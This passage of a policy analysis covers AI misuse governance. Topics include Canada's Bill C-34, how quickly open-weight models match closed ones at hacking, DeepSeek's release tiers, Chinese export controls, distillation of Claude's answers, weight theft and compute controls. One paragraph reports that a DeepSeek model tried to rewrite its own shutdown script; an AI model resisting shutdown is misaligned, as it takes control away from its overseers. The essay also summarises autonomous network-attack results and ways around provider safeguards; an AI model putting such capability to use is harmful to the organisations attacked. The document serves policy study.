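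Some critics think the bill will increase reports to the police anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will push companies to monitor and disclose more conversations. The bill doesn't punish a company for failing to call the police, and a company that took reasonable care has a defence. Still, a company might report a dangerous user because it fears a penalty for handling the user badly, much as banks file reports to protect themselves.

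Under the earlier illustrative figures, a provider that sent the police every alarm remaining after the second review would file about 640,000 reports a year, and some 550,000 of them would concern harmless requests. Violent talk might be even harder to judge than the requests in that example, because so many people write horror stories, play war games or say things in anger.

The Canadian constitution also limits what Parliament can require. *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable searches among those rights. This protection restricts the state, so a company that chooses to scan conversations is in a different legal position from one that the law requires to scan them for suspects. A general duty to search would probably be harder to defend in court than a duty to disclose policies.

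A narrower duty to report could avoid many of the problems. Parliament could require a report only when trained staff have read a conversation and believe that someone faces a serious risk. It could penalise companies for ignoring their own published criteria, rather than for every attacker they miss. The statistics would show how many people each company reported a year, but the police would also have to say how many reports proved useful for anyone to judge whether the criteria worked.

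Parliament may still change the bill. After Follman's article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that by 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year. Even if the bill passes quickly, DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force.

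British Columbia's privacy commissioner is using existing powers to try to find out what happened. The office asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the attacker's interactions with its products. OpenAI didn't comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. Several victims and their families are also suing the company, and their lawyers may seek the same records. Without those records, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers in June 2025 overlooked a clear warning or made a reasonable decision about an ambiguous one.

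## How soon can the same capabilities be had without the provider?

Someone banned by every careful provider can wait for another developer to publish the weights of a comparable model. That wait largely determines how much protection a provider's vetting and monitoring give. For hacking capabilities, the wait has recently been about six months, though estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models range from four to ten months, depending on what researchers measure.

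### Matching new models with old ones

AISI's July 2026 study covered two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, it identified a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

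AISI also tried the models on its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because the next step was too hard or because it lost track of a long plan.

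These comparisons produced the estimate of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, although two models are a small sample.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both always solved. A criminal group would hardly be deterred by these prices.

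According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security found criminal hackers on Russian-language forums already discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. Researchers at Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model they would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

### Why the estimates differ

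Epoch AI uses its index of many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored above the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

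Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6, just above GPT-5 from August 2025 but about two points below Gemini 3 Pro from November. The margins of error are several points wide, so Gemini 3 Pro could count as matched under the generous rule but not under the strict one. Epoch AI also found that the best closed model led by eight points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

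The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. When questions are public, a developer can train on similar ones, or accidentally on the questions themselves. Across 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model matching it was roughly four to six months on public tests in 2026, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers rather than the developer's, where they occasionally run badly. Still, a real company's network is more like a private test than a public one, since the developer is unlikely to have trained its model on it.

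A single model can lag by different amounts on different capabilities. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking skill to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. By October the hacking lag was the longer of the two. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking, and found a longer lag than Epoch AI had found for general capability in May. By then the top open model was GLM-5.3. One likely reason for the longer lag is that closed models became much better at hacking in April, after the release of the models that GLM-5.2 matched.

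All these methods measure gaps that open models have already closed, so they can't show how long a closed model released today will keep its lead. AISI therefore warned that the gap of four to seven months it had measured did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps in hacking ability it had seen in April.

### Kimi K3

The first big test of that warning came on 16 July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Scientific American reported that the model generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not Claude Fable 5, in the company's own benchmarks. If its hacking ability had improved to match, an open-weight model would have caught up with April's frontier in three months.

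Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models on the 32-step attack in a joint assessment that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published on 23 July. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for those models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models reached the final stage on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 reached it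 on none.

An ordinary user would probably have noticed a different gap between the models than these results show. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which block much of this work for the public. Kimi K3's raw ability was much lower, but its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal without special access might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model.

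The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block it. That would explain why the model was so much better at general work than at hacking. US officials have accused Moonshot of such copying, but the test results alone can't establish it, because the company could have produced the same pattern by concentrating on ordinary programming.

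Although Kimi K3 succeeded in only one in ten attempts, the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. They did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the simulation had no human defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms and deliberately included a path to the target.

### From April to November

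Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the Anthropic model as a step up from earlier frontier models. If the lag of four to seven months had held, equally capable open-weight models would have appeared between August and November.

GLM-5.3 was the first serious candidate to match Mythos Preview. Z.ai had released its weights by about early September, and some observers thought it had reached that level. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests it may have fallen a little short, because counting back that far from early September, or even from October, mostly leads to models older than Mythos Preview.

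There is stronger evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched leading closed models. It is Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company put it on its own service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirmed that the open-weight model had matched the best closed models of June on three new simulated networks. The detailed results below are from Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

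| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus software; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| Better-secured version; the attacker starts outside without a password | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

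There were too few attempts to tell which model is better, but the results make a large gap between them unlikely. AISI did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still trail Mythos 5 there.

Moonshot AI matched Mythos 5 on these networks about four and a half months after Anthropic released it, or about five months counting to the promised release date for the weights. Mythos Preview was older and presumably no more capable, so an open-weight equivalent to it took at most about seven months. The forecast was therefore right, although AISI had good reason not to make it.

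Criminals could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot AI's API for nearly two weeks before the weights were due to be released. AISI tested the model through that API, with whatever safeguards the company had chosen, and it refused none of the tasks, so using it was the easiest way around more careful providers. Faisal reports that each successful attack cost about $42 in API fees, though someone who needs several attempts also has to pay for the failed ones.

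By then the best closed models had improved too, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. Yet Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general ability. A regulator who relied on that index would have concluded that closed models no longer had a lead, although they still had a large one on AISI's hardest test. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

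### From a server to a gaming computer

Some downloadable models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. To run the full model at a useful speed, someone would need to own or rent a set of expensive servers.

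Models small enough to run on consumer hardware take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card then costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its newest estimate for consumer hardware. Open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the best models on average during that period, so fitting a model onto one card seems to have added three to nine months.

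If the estimate also applied to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would run on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. It will probably take longer. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which makes those models look better than they are in practice. Its comparison also relied on tests such as science questions, whereas a network attack requires a model to keep working for a long time. In July, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, a home computer would need more than 11 days to process them.

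The extra months make little difference to a criminal group that can rent servers. They matter more to a government that hopes to control open-weight models through data centres, because it loses that option once a dangerous model fits on a home computer.

### What half a year is good for

Withholding a capability may seem pointless if everyone will have it within months. The newsletter Risky Business took roughly this view in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. It agreed with a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and read the warning as an admission that nobody could keep offensive AI capabilities away from malicious users any longer.

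Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, draws a different conclusion from the same trend. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to permanently stop AI capabilities from spreading would fail, or would require very intrusive controls, because any given capability keeps getting cheaper. But the capability first appears in a few expensive models. She calls the period before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to make society harder to attack. AISI calls much the same period "preparation time", meaning the months between a capability appearing in a controlled model and in one that nobody controls.

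In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why there should usually be a delay before smaller developers match the leading companies' capabilities. When developers learn to train models more efficiently, a small company can afford last year's capabilities. The richest companies can combine the same discovery with far more computing power to build a better model. The leaders therefore usually reach new capabilities first, and smaller developers catch up later. During the delay, the few leading companies can warn everyone else, and defenders can use the better model against attackers who have the older one.

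The argument might not hold if a small company discovered a training method and kept it secret, or trained specifically for hacking while the leaders concentrated on other things. It also might not hold if better models stopped helping much with some kinds of defence. But since AISI began testing in 2023, the models best at hacking have always been closed, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might try to take power from humans. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones and will stay ahead. If the companies with closed models had learned to control their own systems, they would have about six months to warn of dangerous open-weight systems and plan a response.

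Preparation time is most useful when defenders can act quickly. A software company that learns of a flaw can often repair it within weeks and send the fix to millions of machines. Nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast. Six months' notice of a model that could help design a pathogen might be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but not to prepare hospitals for an epidemic. AISI also warns against applying the lag it found for hacking to other capabilities.

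### Did the delay help in 2026?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, doubts that withholding Mythos Preview mattered as much as people thought. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April, with more security incidents but no sudden catastrophe. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos Preview, had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm.

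"Black October" followed, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely defended his claim, but he wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive period of repairs.

A quiet September could mean that people had exaggerated the danger, or that defenders had used the months since April to fix the worst flaws. October is just as hard to interpret. A disclosure often means that a defender found and reported a flaw, which is what preparation should lead to, but attackers can also learn from it where to look. One could learn more by comparing software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview with similar software whose makers did not. If the delay helped, attackers using open-weight models should have had less success against the first group.

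Many defenders also had less than seven months. Most members of Project Glasswing joined only in June, about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due. The export order interrupted access to Mythos 5 for two weeks that month. A small hospital's IT department probably never had access, although it benefited if its suppliers had it.

### Repairs that arrive too late

A software fix protects only those who install it. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Hospitals may have to test each update on equipment that keeps patients alive, and the maker of an old scanner may no longer provide updates.

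Security fixes can even help attackers. The developers of Firefox, a browser whose code is public, publish fixes before the corrected version reaches users, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Lambert describes one of these attacks, a website that could steal files from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything else.

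An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, as Lambert notes. But the experiment shows how a race to find vulnerabilities can help attackers too. If a provider's best model helps defenders fix a thousand flaws, and each fix becomes public weeks before people install it, an attacker with a slightly older open-weight model can use the fixes as hints to find a thousand flaws that still exist on people's devices. Software makers could reduce this risk by releasing updates at nearly the same time as they publish the fixes. Automatic updates would also help, at least for browsers and phones.

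Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's models tried to break in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is right about attacks that work the same way everywhere, but a defence helps only the organisations with the staff and money to install it. A lag of half a year is too short for the slowest defenders to replace their old machines.

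### A longer lead inside the companies

All these lags start when a company releases or announces a closed model, but the company has usually had the model for some time before that. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Leading developers sometimes keep their best models private for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can't score models without public results, such as the more powerful ones that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly haven't released.

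Suppose a company finishes a model in January, releases it in June and sees an open-weight equivalent in November. The lag measured from release is five months, but defenders could have had ten months to prepare if the company had warned them in January. Without a warning, the first five months may benefit only the company, which also has to keep the model under control and prevent its theft. If a thief published the weights in February, even defenders warned in January would have only one month to prepare.

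The longer lead strengthens Toner's case for a temporary restriction, but only if companies share what they know. A developer could tell the makers of important software as soon as an internal model showed a new level of hacking skill, and run the model on their code before selling access to anyone. That would give defenders more time without making the public wait longer for the model.

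## Can the release and copying of models be restricted?

Defenders would have more time to prepare if dangerous capabilities took longer to spread beyond the companies that develop them. A capability spreads when a developer publishes a model's weights, when a competitor trains its own model on the original model's answers, or when someone steals the weights. Publication has probably mattered most so far. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American law can't easily stop those companies from publishing.

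### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, one of those companies, DeepSeek, published a 12-page summary of how it will manage severe risks from its models. It still intends to publish weights, but a model it approves for its website and API will need a separate approval before anyone can download it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't decide its level. A model that is mediocre at most things could still face the strictest rules if it is very good at hacking.

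| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

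A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If a model comes too close to one, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek will also test every model it wants to publish without the filters used on its own service, because those filters don't come with the download. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator hired by DeepSeek, found in November that one version of DeepSeek V4-Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A realistic test would also include an attempt to train away the model's own refusals, because a criminal can do that too.

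The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This separation is sensible, but both groups still work for a company that benefits from publishing its models, and the policy gives no regulator the power to overrule them.

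Comparing a new model with existing ones makes some sense, because a criminal who already has one model gains little from another that is no better. But a model's level can fall as other companies release better ones. In June 2026, a DeepSeek model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 would have been L3. By November the best closed models had improved, so the same model could have been L2. Once another company published the weights of a slightly better model, DeepSeek's would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it under its standard procedure even though it would be no less dangerous than before.

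Fixed red lines could correct for this, but DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, reports that DeepSeek will also record how much each model adds to the total risk over time. That record could reveal a gradual increase if the company acts on it. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it does, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

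The strictest level may rarely apply, since open-weight models have usually been months behind the best closed ones. Most of DeepSeek's releases will probably be L1 or L2. If DeepSeek holds back a model, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Alibaba can still publish theirs.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could restrict all of these companies at once. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

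China could restrict exports of models that have 2 trillion or more parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. China would completely ban exports of some other technologies, including AI systems that generate and alter malicious code by themselves.

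The draft contains a generous exception that would let companies keep publishing China's largest models. The commerce ministry explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that companies would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through an API, a website or an app. A company would need a licence to install such a model on a customer's machines abroad. It could get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as when it uses its own cloud there. Moonshot AI might therefore find it easier to publish a large model than to sell a private copy to a foreign bank.

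The controls would give Beijing more say over private transfers of unpublished technology, but they would do little to stop a foreign hacker. AISI had no trouble using Kimi K3.1 Pro for simulated attacks through Moonshot AI's API, a route that the draft explicitly leaves open. The size threshold is also a crude measure of danger, since developers keep making smaller models more capable. The clause on world-leading capabilities might cover some of these smaller models, depending on how officials measure their capabilities.

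One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, where it is going and what it is for. The announcement doesn't list publishing weights as one of these situations, so it is unclear whether a developer has to register first. A week after the announcement, Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it evidently didn't expect the rules to prevent this.

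The automatic licences matter mainly because officials could later restrict the supply of models by ending the exception, without building a new system. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. However, the heads of Chinese AI laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

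### Should governments limit open release?

The best reason to limit publishing models is that nobody can undo it. The Center for a New American Security's report *Red Lines* (2026) describes advanced Chinese AI, most of which is available for download, as a serious and growing threat to American national security.

Some Chinese scholars want limits too. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University to let developers publish basic models after a simple filing, require a security assessment for frontier models, and keep the technology most important to national security mostly closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of any model that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The ban on models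 that can find vulnerabilities could prohibit nearly every leading open-weight model, because any good programming model can find some.

Open weights offer privacy and independence from a provider. They also let researchers examine how a model works and let a government run it on classified data. The US government's order to Anthropic in June strengthened the case for independence. DeepSeek also argues that open weights make society less dependent on any single point of failure.

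Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that American customers wouldn't accept an API from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter their market. Publication also helps China cope with its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Developers elsewhere can improve a published model, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it, without using the computers of the company that made it.

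Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing will step in only when it sees security risks that it can't reduce in other ways and that outweigh these benefits. He gives several reasons why that point may be further off than outsiders expect:

- An attacker needs more than a model. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities, skilled security staff with a great deal of computing power had been working with it.
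- Developers can take other precautions, such as keeping dangerous information out of the training data.
- American companies will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Chinese officials time to block the next release.

The first argument was stronger when Webster made it in August than it is now. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since completed attacks on simulated company networks by itself, so an attacker needs less skill than before. Filtering the training data is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can be useful to most people while knowing little about dangerous viruses, but it has to understand software to write it. Chinese officials can learn from American mistakes only once they hear about them, and American companies have sometimes taken months to disclose them.

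The United States can do little about Chinese releases directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but even that rule exempted published weights. The department withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect, and by August 2026 nothing had replaced it, according to Cheung and Wang. By July some people in Washington were talking about banning open-weight models from particular countries. Such a ban could keep Chinese models out of American companies, but it probably wouldn't stop hackers from using them.

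A compulsory delay might be a better compromise than a ban. A developer could give the weights of a model with new hacking abilities to the makers of important software first, and publish the weights some months later. DeepSeek's policy already mentions phased release as something to consider for L2 models. A delay would preserve most of the benefits of publication while giving defenders a chance to prepare. But the Chinese and American governments would both have to enforce it, or developers in one country would publish first.

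### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop a competitor from learning from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but a customer can ignore the contract and try to do so in secret.

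In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three immediately answered reporters' requests for comment.

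Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through commercial resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. Across all the accounts, the average was about 700 exchanges, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. To find the campaigns, Anthropic had to compare accounts and look for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repeated patterns in the questions.

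The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it traced the Moonshot AI campaign partly through request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's conclusions because it didn't publish the underlying logs. It also has a commercial interest in slowing these competitors.

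Even if all the figures are right, they don't show how much the copying helped. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 33 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions that developers use in pretraining, but it might be valuable in the later stages of training, where a smaller number of good examples can teach a model a skill. DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million tokens, which probably can't explain much of its success.

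Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive. They can check the identity of heavy users, look for linked accounts, share warnings with each other and hide the model's detailed reasoning. These measures are more likely to work against distillation than against ordinary misuse, because a competitor needs hundreds of thousands of answers, while a criminal may need only a few. But each measure also inconveniences customers. Hiding the reasoning, for example, would also hide it from honest developers who want to understand why a model made a mistake.

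Governments could punish the companies that benefit from copying. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested possible sanctions over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Sanctions might deter a company that wants American customers or investors, but they wouldn't remove the copied abilities from weights that people had already downloaded.

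### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the complete model, including the abilities that the provider's classifiers would have blocked. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights, from bribing staff to compromising the equipment it buys. They also defined five security levels, based on the attackers each should withstand.

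| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate effort by the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A provider therefore needs level 5 to keep a model from a leading state determined to get it. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach that level yet, and that doing so would probably take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar limit. The stricter security it introduced in May 2025 did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company using new methods or compromised employees.

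Some of the measures needed to protect model weights are ordinary good security, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. Others would change how a company works. At the highest level of security, it would train models on isolated networks, run them on hardware that can produce answers without revealing the weights, and physically limit how fast data can leave.

The last of these works because models are much larger than the answers they produce. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy 1.4 terabytes of weights in about three hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 13 days, during which someone might notice. But the provider has to limit each machine separately, because its total traffic could be large enough to hide a whole model. If a large provider sent 3 billion answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, they would add up to 6 terabytes.

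A state that steals a model may well keep it to itself, since publishing it would alert the victim and give rivals the same advantage. The theft would still be dangerous, but it would not necessarily give defenders less time to prepare for criminals. A gang or an angry employee, however, might sell or publish the weights, so even level 3 could protect the public without being enough to stop a state. The same applies to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose weights will also be worth stealing if it withholds an L3 model.

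### How many chips does it take?

Someone who has the weights still has to run them, so a government might be able to restrict the necessary machines. Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing 1,400 gigabytes of weights takes at least 18 chips. The model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation. Servers usually contain eight such chips, so an operator would probably use three servers, with 24 chips in total.

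| Model | Size at 4 bits per parameter | Fewest chips that can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,400 GB | 18 with 80 GB each, or 5 with 288 GB each |
| 35 billion parameters | 17.5 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |

Newer chips have much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them has more than enough for the larger model. Someone willing to wait could also keep most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

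An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale. Webster notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But full capacity means serving many users at once, and an attacker can get by with far less hardware. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per H100, renting 24 of them would cost $72 an hour, which a ransomware gang could afford but many teenagers could not.

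### Cloud companies as a second control point

Most people who want to run a very large model will rent the chips, which gives cloud companies a chance to intervene. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these models' risks if they apply at the right choke points.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes an early version of such a control. The US government would set a compute threshold based on what it takes to develop a frontier model, and update it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who exceeded the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials could then restrict particular customers instead of banning chip sales to a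 whole country. Cloud companies can cut off rented computing power at any time, which isn't possible with a chip that has already been shipped.

Heim, Fist and colleagues expanded this idea in 2024, in the study of data-centre companies discussed earlier. They proposed four roles for a cloud company. As a securer, it protects its customers' models and its own infrastructure from theft. As a record keeper, it records who rented how many chips. As a verifier, it checks what a customer has told a regulator, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain size. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

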